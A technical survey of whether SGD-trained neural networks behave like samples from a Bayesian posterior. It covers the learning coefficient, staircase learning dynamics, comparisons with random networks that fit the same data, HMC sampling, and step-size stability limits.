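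If SGD runs end at 5+, that counts against both posterior versions of the landscape view, but not against the broad version that includes barriers. That result can't show that the optimizer matters, because Chen and colleagues used only SGD. A direct comparison with the posterior would need to know how often runs end at each polygon when their starting points are drawn from the prior, which Chen and colleagues did not report.

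### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link between SGD's transitions and the posterior's, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if training moves from solution A to solution B, then at some sample size the posterior also switches from A to B. They do not claim the reverse. The posterior can switch between two solutions that are far apart or separated by a barrier without SGD ever making that move, as in their example of the switch from 5 to 6.

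Ignoring the constants, the two free energies cross when

n / log n = (rise in λ) / (fall in loss)

This equation always has a solution if the loss falls and λ rises, but it has none if both fall, because B was already better on both counts. For a single transition, then, the hypothesis mostly amounts to the claim that λ rises whenever the loss drops. That claim could be false, but it is much weaker than a prediction of which solution a run will reach.

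Under the hypothesis, if training visits a chain of solutions in the same order as the posterior does, the loss should fall by less per unit of λ at each step than at the step before. The loss falls by about 0.018 per unit of λ from 4+ to 5 and by about 0.005 from 5 to 5+, so the longest chain meets this condition. According to the formula, the posterior switches from 4+ to 5 at about n = 380.

The analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions between 4-gons, because the predicted switches occur at such small sample sizes that slight changes in the constants could remove them.

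The switch from the 5-gon to 5+ shows how little an antecedent can mean. By the formula, 5+ becomes more probable than the 5-gon at about 1,600 examples, or about 3,500 with the factor of one half in the likelihood. The antecedent therefore exists, but by then the 6-gon holds almost all the probability, so 5+ only moves from third place to second. SGD made the switch with 1,000 examples, when the formula still gave the 5-gon about 30 times the probability of 5+.

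### Opposing staircases in a gridworld

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, looks for the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Loss is replaced by regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own. A setting's posterior weight becomes exp(−n × regret) times the prior, and Elliott and colleagues prove a version of Watanabe's formula for this posterior under certain conditions. The learning coefficient now measures how plentiful settings with nearly optimal regret are.

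The agent is a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid that gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for getting there sooner. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly instead of estimating it from play. They trained a 15-layer convolutional network to control the mouse, using a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

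Training usually went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever it was placed. The regret stayed roughly level within each phase and dropped quickly between phases.

By contrast, the LLC rose with each phase. Across 25 networks trained with the cheese placed anywhere in 60% of episodes, the average estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Estimates varied widely between networks in the later two phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85, but the increases between phases were larger. Agents skipped the second phase when the reward depended only weakly on speed and the cheese was often away from the corner.

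An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would look competent when the cheese was in the corner but would often ignore it elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this is how a simpler policy can hide a better one while data are limited. They treat the number of episodes seen so far as analogous to the sample size.

During the third phase the LLC slowly fell in every run, although the mouse's behaviour and its regret hardly changed. The posterior favours a lower λ at equal regret, and Elliott and colleagues interpret the fall as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. But SGD's noise and finite step size can also push a run towards flatter places. An even simpler explanation may be that the policy became more decisive. If the network converts its outputs into action probabilities with a softmax, it approaches a fully decisive policy only as those outputs grow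 without limit. As the policy becomes more decisive, small changes in the weights affect it less, so the LLC estimate can fall without any change in how the network solves the task. Measuring the LLC again after rescaling the outputs to a common size would help to distinguish these explanations.

### The same staircase without a posterior

Falling loss and rising complexity are weak evidence for the posterior, since deep linear networks show the same pattern without one. Levine gives the exact solution for a network that multiplies two matrices together and learns by gradient flow, which goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. If the starting weights line up with the target's main directions, the learning problem splits into separate equations, one for each direction. Write s for the target's strength along a direction and a for how much of it the network has learned so far. Then

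τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. When a is small it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off as it reaches s. Starting from a = 0.001 with τ = 1, a direction with strength 2 gets halfway at time 1.9, and one with strength 1 at time 3.5. The loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus between them while the next direction is still tiny.

Each step lowers the loss and also makes the network more complex by almost any measure. A 6 × 6 matrix takes 11 numbers to specify if it is built from one direction, 20 if built from two and 27 if built from three. The order of the steps depends only on the strengths and the starting weights, and the number of training examples does not appear in the equation. If a starts ten times smaller, the step for the direction with strength 1 comes about 1.15 time units later. A posterior has no such dependence because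 it has no starting point.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) finds the same mechanism beyond linear networks, in ReLU networks, convolutional networks and a linear form of attention. In its two-unit example, each network first pauses near a saddle, a critical point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. There the network computes something a single unit could compute, and it then moves on to a solution that needs two. Levine also describes a theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few inputs. Training moves from saddle to saddle there too, and the time spent near each one depends on how many new inputs the network has to combine at once.

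In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive the same effect from both theories. They trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They modelled training as a Bayesian process with sudden transitions, and predicted that the influence of one example on another would peak at the transitions and could change sign. Both predictions held. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, and hurt while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example showed the same pattern. They also derived the changing influence directly from the equations of gradient descent, with similar results, so the results for this network are no reason to prefer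 the Bayesian model.

Separating the two accounts requires cases where they predict different steps. One could vary the size of the starting weights while keeping the posterior fixed, or find a landscape where the fastest route downhill leads to a solution with low posterior probability. The polygons come close to the second case, since SGD reached 5+ while the posterior concentrated on the 6-gon.

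In the open problem "Opposing staircases", Levine asks for a rigorous link in the deep linear case, where both sides are explicit. The first difficulty is that the definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but the plateaus of a deep linear network are at saddles. Near a saddle there are always parameter settings with lower loss, so the volume of settings with loss below a threshold does not shrink to zero as the threshold falls to the saddle's loss. Levine asks for the right replacement for the LLC at each saddle, and then for a proof or disproof that this quantity rises as the loss falls.

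Levine mentions a two-sided candidate, which measures the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and takes the exponent with which this volume shrinks as ε does. The problem is that this exponent can fall as the loss falls. This happens in the smallest possible network, which has two parameters, a and b, and the loss ½(1 − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's by about ab. The area where |ab| is below ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, where ab = 1, the nearly optimal settings form a strip around a curve with a width proportional to √ε, so the exponent is 1/2.

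Larger networks have a related problem. Near any saddle, the settings with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface that separates higher loss from lower, and the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's shrinks no faster than ε. The two-sided exponent is therefore at most 1 at every saddle, however many directions the network has learned, so it cannot keep rising from plateau to plateau as the estimated LLC does.

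Levine suggests first running the existing LLC estimator along a simulated staircase. At a saddle, the estimator can return a negative number if its samples move to regions of lower loss. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at their most degenerate 4-gons, but attributed them to the sampler's step size.

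## Trained networks compared with random networks that fit the same data

Chen and colleagues could compare SGD with the posterior in detail because their network has only 18 parameters. For larger networks, researchers can make a cruder comparison with networks that were never trained. They draw weights at random from the distribution that SGD starts from and keep only the networks that classify every training example correctly. These networks are an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the starting distribution and whose likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. They followed no training path, so if trained networks consistently differ from them, training caused the difference.

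Researchers use such comparisons to support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that most networks that fit the training data also do well on new data. The second is that SGD reaches each kind of solution about as often as random drawing does. The first can be true without the second, for example if random solutions score 90% on new data but SGD always finds one of the rare solutions that score 98%. The landscape view needs the second claim, and the volume hypothesis needs both to explain why trained networks generalise.

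### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested fair sampling on two-class problems. They defined a network's function as the list of labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test images, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, so there are about 10³⁰ possible functions.

The estimate of how often SGD finds each function comes from between 10,000 and a million training runs, each with newly drawn starting weights. Each run stops at the end of the first pass through the data at which the network gets every training example right. The network then labels the test set, and the estimate is based on how many runs give each set of labels.

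The Bayesian probability of a function f that fits the training set S is

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that a random, untrained network computes f, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit S. P(S) is the same for every f, so the odds between two fitting functions are the same as in untrained networks. Minus the logarithm of P(f) is the free energy of the region of weights that compute f, up to a constant. The comparison therefore tests the free-energy ordering without using λ.

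Randomly drawn networks would almost never fit a realistic training set, so Mingard and colleagues calculate P_B with a Gaussian process. The outputs of a very wide random network on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, because each output is a sum of many small random contributions. The correlations in this distribution depend only on the architecture and the inputs. For squared-error loss, one can condition the distribution exactly on the training labels, draw outputs for the test inputs and use their signs as labels. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, Mingard and colleagues need a further approximation.

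The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images of digits and clothes, film reviews and ionosphere data. They also agreed for four variants of SGD, including Adam. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the Bayesian probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found the few most probable functions, which had low test error.

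Mingard and colleagues also found differences between optimizers, which they call second-order. Training a fully connected network on handwritten digits with Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta or RMSprop gave slightly different distributions over functions. Changing the batch size also altered how often Adam reached each function, though changing the learning rate could compensate. This trade-off would be expected if the ratio of learning rate to batch size set a temperature, but the posterior in this experiment has no temperature, because every function in it fits the training data perfectly. A defender of the landscape view could reply that two networks with perfect accuracy can still differ in cross-entropy loss, and that the temperature acts on this difference.

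When probabilities range over hundreds of orders of magnitude, two estimates can agree closely on a logarithmic plot even if they differ by a factor of ten for individual functions. In a matched pair, a factor of ten would be a large effect of the optimizer. A million runs also give little information about functions that SGD finds less than once in a million runs. For squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues compare the probabilities of functions that both methods found, so a function that only SGD reached would not count against the agreement.

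A more basic weakness is the Gaussian process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues made their layers wide relative to the input to stay close to the limit. But as a network of the usual kind approaches infinite width, gradient descent changes the features in its hidden layers less and less, and training comes to resemble fitting a linear model, so the training path has little effect on what the network learns. Close agreement between trained and random networks at such widths is weak evidence about narrower networks, whose hidden layers change a lot during training.

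### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled the posterior of a network of ordinary width. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior. After each long slide, the sampler accepts or rejects the particle's new position. This corrects for numerical error, so in the long run the samples follow the posterior exactly.

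This takes a very large amount of computation because every small movement of the particle requires calculating the slope over the whole training set. The network was a 20-layer image classifier, and the training set was 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each recorded position took 70,248 slope calculations, so three chains of 290 positions each took about 61 million passes through the data. The first 50 positions of each chain were discarded as warm-up.

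Izmailov and colleagues average the predictions of the posterior samples and measure how often another method's most likely class matches that of the average. They test on ordinary images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
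| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Average of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGD with added noise (Langevin dynamics) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

The HMC row gives the agreement between one chain and the other two combined, which shows how much agreement to expect from a method that samples the posterior correctly.

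A single SGD network agrees with the posterior average on only 85.5% of ordinary images, but a single sample from the posterior would also differ from that average, because the posterior contains many networks that disagree with each other. The average of 50 trained networks is therefore a fairer test of SGD. Its agreement with the posterior average is 2.5 percentage points lower than HMC's agreement with itself, a gap of about 250 images out of 10,000. Some of that gap would exist even if training sampled correctly from the posterior, because 50 networks give a rougher average than the 240 in one HMC chain. Plain training came as close to the posterior as Langevin dynamics, a method designed to sample from it.

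The difference is larger on corrupted images, which are off-distribution. On these, the average of 50 trained networks agrees with HMC 6.7 percentage points less often than HMC agrees with itself. It is also about six points more accurate than the posterior, although slightly less accurate on ordinary images. Trained networks and posterior samples therefore give similar answers on inputs like the training data and noticeably different answers on other inputs.

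This result counts against the strongest version of the landscape view, in which training samples from the posterior at its natural temperature. It is less clear whether it counts against the version with one adjustable temperature. Izmailov and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made the posterior's predictions much more robust to corruption, so a colder posterior might come closer to the trained networks. The prior could also explain part of the difference, since they used a Gaussian with variance 1/5 instead of SGD's starting distribution. But they found that accuracy depended little on the prior's width or shape, so the prior is less likely to be the whole explanation.

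Wenzel and colleagues had found earlier that the posterior did worse than a single SGD network unless they lowered its temperature. Izmailov and colleagues trace this mostly to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Augmentation in effect adds data, and in the tempered posterior, extra data and a lower temperature have the same effect. A comparison between SGD and the posterior can therefore go wrong just because the two use different effective numbers of examples.

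The HMC samples may not represent the posterior perfectly either. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether separate chains agreed, and about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passed a standard diagnostic. But some weights differed greatly between chains, so the chains were exploring different parts of parameter space. They found no evidence of this in the predictions, but they acknowledge that no sampler can rule out a large region that it never visited.

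### Guessing weights until the network fits

A more literal way to remove the training path is to guess weights until a network fits the training data. The idea grew out of a suspicion that the optimizer matters less than people thought. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained the same image classifier with 13 optimizers, two of which did not use gradients, and all 13 generalised far better than a linear model. So no single optimizer is responsible for generalisation, but the 13 could still have reached different solutions.

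Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found networks that fit the training data without using an optimizer. Their guess-and-check procedure draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. They applied it to two-class image problems with 2 to 32 training examples, using LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. LeNet can fit the training set perfectly and still get all 10,000 test examples wrong, but random drawing rarely found solutions that generalised very badly. The networks it found were about as accurate as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up much more volume than bad ones, and named this the volume hypothesis.

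How similar the random networks are to SGD-trained ones depends on how one compares them. Scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies everything correctly lowers its loss without changing any answer, so Chiang and colleagues first rescale each layer's weights to a standard size. They then compare only networks whose rescaled loss falls in the same narrow range. In the slides for a talk, they say that without this grouping SGD would do much better, because most of the random networks have a high loss.

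Grouping networks by loss is reasonable if the question is whether volume decides between solutions of equal loss. But the comparison then leaves out SGD's tendency to reach low-loss solutions, and its result depends on how the loss is rescaled. Peleg and Hein rescaled it by how sharply the network's output can change with its input. When they widened the network, random networks at a fixed loss appeared to get better if loss was measured as Chiang and colleagues did, and worse if it was measured Peleg and Hein's way.

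Peleg and Hein also found that the gap between the two methods depended on the starting weights. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 networks with each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test set and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, SGD reached 96.3% and guess-and-check stayed at 82.8%.

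The size of the weights did not affect guess-and-check, because doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network without biases doubles all its outputs and leaves the class with the largest output the same. The size strongly affects SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every training example is on the right side of the decision boundary. The slope is then almost zero, and SGD stops with the boundary still close to some training examples. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them.

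This experiment is close to one of the tests of the trajectory view. Changing the size of the starting weights did not change the random networks' distribution over functions, but it changed SGD's average accuracy by almost 13 points. SGD therefore cannot be sampling fairly at both sizes, and the size at which it matched the random networks was a poor choice for training.

Guess-and-check accepts any network that classifies the training data perfectly, whereas SGD lowers the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the boundary moves away from the examples. A posterior based on cross-entropy would also prefer boundaries far from the examples, so the loss, rather than the training path, might explain SGD's advantage. Peleg and Hein provide some evidence that the loss does not explain all of this advantage. They stopped well-initialised SGD after one pass through the data, when its rescaled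 losses were similar to those of the random networks, and SGD still had better test accuracy at the same loss. They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already fit the training data, and further training improved test accuracy in almost every case.

Peleg and Hein's main experiment varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved SGD's test accuracy in all of their settings but left the accuracy of random networks about the same. Width also did not change the probability that a random network fits the data. So the solutions in the larger parameter space were no better on average, but SGD found better ones, with larger margins between the examples and the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers reduced the accuracy of random networks, and it either reduced SGD's accuracy or left it the same. They attribute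 the harm from depth to the architecture, since it occurs without any training.

### Counting networks with up to 600 examples

All these experiments are limited to a tiny number of examples. A random labelling matches 32 two-class examples about once in four billion attempts. With 600 examples in ten classes, the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, so even if random networks fit the data much more often than random labellings do, nobody will find a fit by random sampling.

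*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) replaces guess-and-check with an estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It uses networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2^N possible settings. The paper writes g(A, Q) for the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. At perfect training accuracy, the value of Q where g is largest is the test accuracy that guess-and-check would almost certainly give.

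They estimate g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. It walks through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time (between three and nine here). It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

so it always accepts moves to rarer kinds of network and often rejects moves to common ones. The true g is unknown at first, so the algorithm starts with the same guess everywhere and multiplies the guess for the current kind by a factor each time it visits. Kinds that it visits often get larger estimates, which makes the walk avoid them. Once the walk visits all kinds about equally often, the estimates are roughly in proportion to the truth. The algorithm then reduces the factor and repeats the process until the corrections are negligible. The longest runs took 645 hours.

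Pakman and colleagues used three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They compared the peak of g with networks trained by a version of gradient descent for binary weights. They used Adam for both full-batch and small-batch training, so the form they call SGD is not plain SGD. The test accuracies for the smallest network on handwritten digits were as follows.

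| Training images | Random networks that fit | Small-batch training | Full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Small-batch training was ahead by 27.4 points with 30 images and by 6.7 with 600. The pattern was similar for the other networks and for a dataset of clothing images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data.

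The gap shrank mostly between 30 and 300 images, where it fell in every case. Between 300 and 600, the gap for small-batch training rose in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. These rises were about one point or less and could easily be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs. But the evidence for a steady decline comes mostly from the comparison with the smallest training set.

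With more digit images, full-batch training's advantage over random networks shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio of error rates. With 30 images, random networks had an error rate of 71.5%, against 41.3% for full-batch training. With 600, the rates were 25.0% and 11.5%. The ratio therefore rose from 1.7 to 2.2, and it rose for all three networks. On the clothing images, the advantage shrank by both measures.

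### Why the amount of data matters

Pakman and colleagues attribute an apparent contradiction between two earlier results to sample size. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that random solutions generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used many more examples and estimated volumes by simulating the network's weights like a system of molecules. In many of their cases, the most common low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

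A simple calculation shows why both can be right. A network that gets a fraction ε of all inputs wrong fits n random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose networks with 10% error are a thousand times as common as networks with 1% error. About 4% of the 10%-error networks fit 30 examples, compared with 74% of the 1%-error networks, so the worse kind still outnumbers the better kind by about 57 to 1 among the networks that fit. With 300 examples, about 5% of the better kind fit, but only two in a hundred trillion of the worse kind, so almost all the networks that fit are the better kind. Random networks that fit the data therefore generalise badly when there are few examples and well when there are many, whatever SGD does.

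With more examples, the accuracy gap between SGD-trained networks and random networks that fit the same data can shrink even if SGD's preferences among solutions are as strong as before. This is because two methods that both approach perfect accuracy must also approach each other. A small gap with many examples therefore does not show that SGD samples fairly.

The results of Pakman and colleagues allow a rough check. As the data grow, the peak in the distribution of random networks' test accuracy becomes narrower, so random networks become more alike. Near the peak, the logarithm of the number of networks falls off roughly as a parabola:

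log g(Q) ≈ log g(Q*) − ½ · k · (Q − Q*)²

where Q* is the accuracy at the peak and k is the curvature. If the gap between trained and random networks halves, the trained networks are still just as unusual among the random ones if k has quadrupled in the meantime. Pakman and colleagues report that the curvature increased with the number of examples in every case. The trained networks could therefore be about as rare at 600 examples as at 30, even though the gap is much smaller. To test fair sampling, one would have to compare how rare the trained networks are and not only how accurate.

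Binary weights make counting possible, but ordinary networks have continuous weights, which limits how far these results carry over. Pakman and colleagues do not claim to model large-scale training.

### What theory predicts about random solutions

Several theorems now explain why random solutions generalise when there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a ReLU network with W units in each of D layers, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings within a bounded range that fit the n training examples to a small tolerance. Suppose that a much smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could produce the correct outputs. Then the error of the random network is, with high probability, at most about

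w · d · W · D / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The size of the smallest network that explains the data appears in the formula, even though the random draw has no preference for small networks.

The large network can contain the small one in many ways. In each layer, w of the W units reproduce the small network, and each of these has W incoming weights, so about w · W · D weights must stay close to particular values. The others, most of the roughly W² · D weights in the large network, can take almost any value because they don't affect the output. The good settings therefore fill a fraction of the weight space of at least about e^(−C), where C is w · W · D times a logarithmic factor and a factor of up to about d.

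A bad setting, meaning one with error above ε, fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). So on average, the bad settings that fit the data fill at most that fraction of the space. The chance of drawing a bad setting from those that fit is then at most about e^(C − εn), which becomes tiny as ε rises above C/n.

With W = 100, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 2, the product w · d · W · D is 10,000, while the large network has about 100,000 weights. If one ignores the constants and logarithms, a million examples would bring the error below 1%, compared with 10% for a bound based on the number of weights. With realistic constants the numbers would be much worse, so the formula is more useful for seeing what the error depends on than for predicting its value.

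Earlier proofs of this kind, including one by Buzaglo and colleagues in 2024, assumed weights from a discrete set, as in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues. Continuous weights are harder because a single exact copy of the small network has zero volume. Madhow and Wang's proof therefore requires the small network to keep working when all its weights change slightly. The factor of d arises because errors from these changes can build up from layer to layer.

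Madhow and Wang also bound the error when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. The bound is W times that fraction, up to logarithmic factors, so for a network with 100 units per layer it is uninformative once more than 1% of the labels are wrong.

These theorems support the claim that random solutions generalise, but they don't show whether SGD samples those solutions fairly. They also give only an upper limit on the error of random networks, so SGD could do much better than guess-and-check without contradicting them. Gradient descent provably does better in some settings of matrix factorisation, where the network is a product of matrices, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them, and the task is to recover a matrix from limited information about it. In this task, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied together.

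Experiments partly disagree about how width and depth affect random networks. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width made no difference and deeper random networks did worse. In those of Pakman and colleagues, wider random networks were usually better, and depth had mixed effects. The effect of the architecture seems to depend on the details of the task, so it is hard to say in general how much of a trained network's accuracy comes from volume alone.

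### Measuring the volume around a trained network

None of the methods described so far can measure how much volume belongs to a particular network of realistic size. Scherlis and Belrose estimate it by starting at the trained weights and moving away in random directions until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ). They use the distances to calculate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in this region. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated this probability at 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

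Volume grows with distance raised to the power of the number of parameters, so with a million parameters, a direction that extends 1% further counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. A few random directions will almost certainly miss the longest ones, so an estimate based on them is usually far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions along which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which they find using the running averages that Adam keeps during training. Since the method almost never overestimates by much, a larger estimate is nearly always better. They still do not know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

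Researchers tested whether bad solutions have less volume by training an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters in two ways. One network was trained normally, and the other had an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images, so it learned to fit the training data but generalise badly. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, whether volume was measured using predictions on test images or on the ordinary training images. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the extra term slowed its learning, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

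The result is only indirect evidence that solutions that generalise have more volume. Many distant weight settings can compute the same function, so the region around one of them is only part of the volume of that behaviour. The poisoned network also had a different loss, so we can't tell from its small volume how often ordinary SGD would end up in such a region.

Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training. They suggest using the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in the starting weights change the final ones. One could then test fair sampling directly by comparing the share of starting points that lead to a behaviour with the share of random networks that show it among those that fit the same data.

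## Step size and gradient noise on losses with flat valleys

The posterior ranks solutions by free energy, and that ranking does not depend on the optimizer's step size. But gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a minimum with steep walls, however much volume that minimum has. Step size is therefore the simplest setting that could lead training to a solution the posterior ranks lower.

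### The steepest minimum that a step size allows

Near a minimum in one dimension, the loss is roughly ½Sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and S is the second derivative. The slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS) · x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η. For η = 0.1 the limit is 20. If S is 22, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so the run crosses the minimum and lands 20% farther away on the other side.

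With many parameters, a bowl has several main directions, and the rule applies to each separately. Whether a run can stay in the bowl therefore depends on the sharpness, which is the largest second derivative. Flat directions have S = 0 and don't affect stability. A valley can have a very low λ because most of its directions are flat, but one steep direction is enough to make it unstable.

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the rule as a condition on the minimum. For a given step size, gradient descent can converge only to global minima that are flat enough.

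The limit also depends on the optimizer. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) prove in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that ordinary momentum with parameter μ raises it to (2 + 2μ)/η, and that Nesterov momentum lowers it to (2 + 2μ)/((1 + 2μ)η). For μ = 0.9 these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η. With η = 0.03, the sharpness limit is about 67 for plain gradient descent, 127 for ordinary momentum and 45 for Nesterov momentum.

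### Two minima and two step sizes

Suppose a loss with two parameters has two equally low minima. Minimum A is a valley with excess loss K = 50x² and a flat floor of length 1 in the y direction. Minimum B is a bowl with K = x²/2 + y²/2, where x and y are measured from its own centre.

If the prior has the same density at both, each minimum's posterior weight is the integral of exp(−nK). This comes to √(π/(50n)) for A and 2π/n for B, so

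odds of A over B = √(n/(200π))

A is the more probable minimum once n exceeds about 628, and at 10,000 examples it leads by about 4 to 1.

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sharpness | 100 | 1 |
| Posterior share at n = 10,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Change in x per step, η = 0.05 | × −4 | × 0.95 |
| Change in x per step, η = 0.01 | × 0 | × 0.99 |

With η = 0.05, a run that is one millionth of a unit from the bottom of A is a full unit away after ten steps. It can settle only in B, the minimum with the higher free energy. Gradient descent with this step size would never stay in A, even at a million examples, where the posterior would favour A by about 40 to 1. With η = 0.01 both minima are stable, and the starting point determines which one a run reaches.

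No single temperature can explain both the odds and the final loss. Replacing n by an effective number of examples N gives odds of √(N/(200π)), so a small enough N could explain the odds alone. For A to hold only one run in a hundred, N would have to be about 0.06, and the posterior's average excess loss in B would then be about 16. But gradient descent without noise brings the excess loss in B down to zero, which corresponds to an infinite N and should favour A overwhelmingly.

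We can remove the effect of temperature on the valleys' relative weight by replacing B with a short valley, C, that has K = x²/2 and a length of 0.05. A and C both have λ = 1/2, so N cancels and A has exactly twice the weight of C at every temperature. Gradient descent can rest in both valleys of this matched pair at η = 0.01, but only in C at η = 0.05.

The broadest landscape view has the same problem, because sharpness depends on the units of the parameters. Substituting x = u/10 turns 50x² into u²/2, and gradient descent on u with η = 0.05 can then stay in A. This change of units does not affect the posterior odds or λ.

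The example simplifies real training in several ways. The walls of A are equally steep along its whole length, so a run has no flatter part to move to. Both minima keep their simple shape at any distance, but a real network's loss changes shape as a run bounces away, so the run may not end up in B. A run that started exactly on the floor of A would stay there, though random starting weights make this practically impossible. The example also has no gradient noise.

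### The edge of stability

In real networks the sharpness usually reaches the limit by itself. Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks with gradient descent on the whole training set at every step, and found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. In this regime, which they call the edge of stability, the loss moved up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They saw this pattern in fully connected and convolutional networks, a small transformer trained on text, and deep linear networks.

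One of their experiments shows that the step size holds the sharpness down. They trained with η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped rising only when the run was back at the edge of stability.

The limit affects ordinary step sizes too. When Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for VGG, a standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Gradient descent could follow that path only with η below 0.0009, which would take at least 16,622 steps. They trained the same network in 329 steps with η = 0.16, where the limit on sharpness is 12.5. If one direction is 178 times as steep, a solution's posterior weight falls by a factor of only about 13, because volume shrinks with the square root of the curvature, but gradient descent at η = 0.16 cannot settle at the steeper solution.

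*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why such runs do not diverge. When a run bounces between the walls of a valley, at a distance x from the middle, the slope includes an extra term, ½x² times the slope of the sharpness. Each downhill step on the loss is therefore also a small downhill step on the sharpness. Larger bounces reduce the sharpness faster, and the bouncing dies down once the sharpness is below 2/η.

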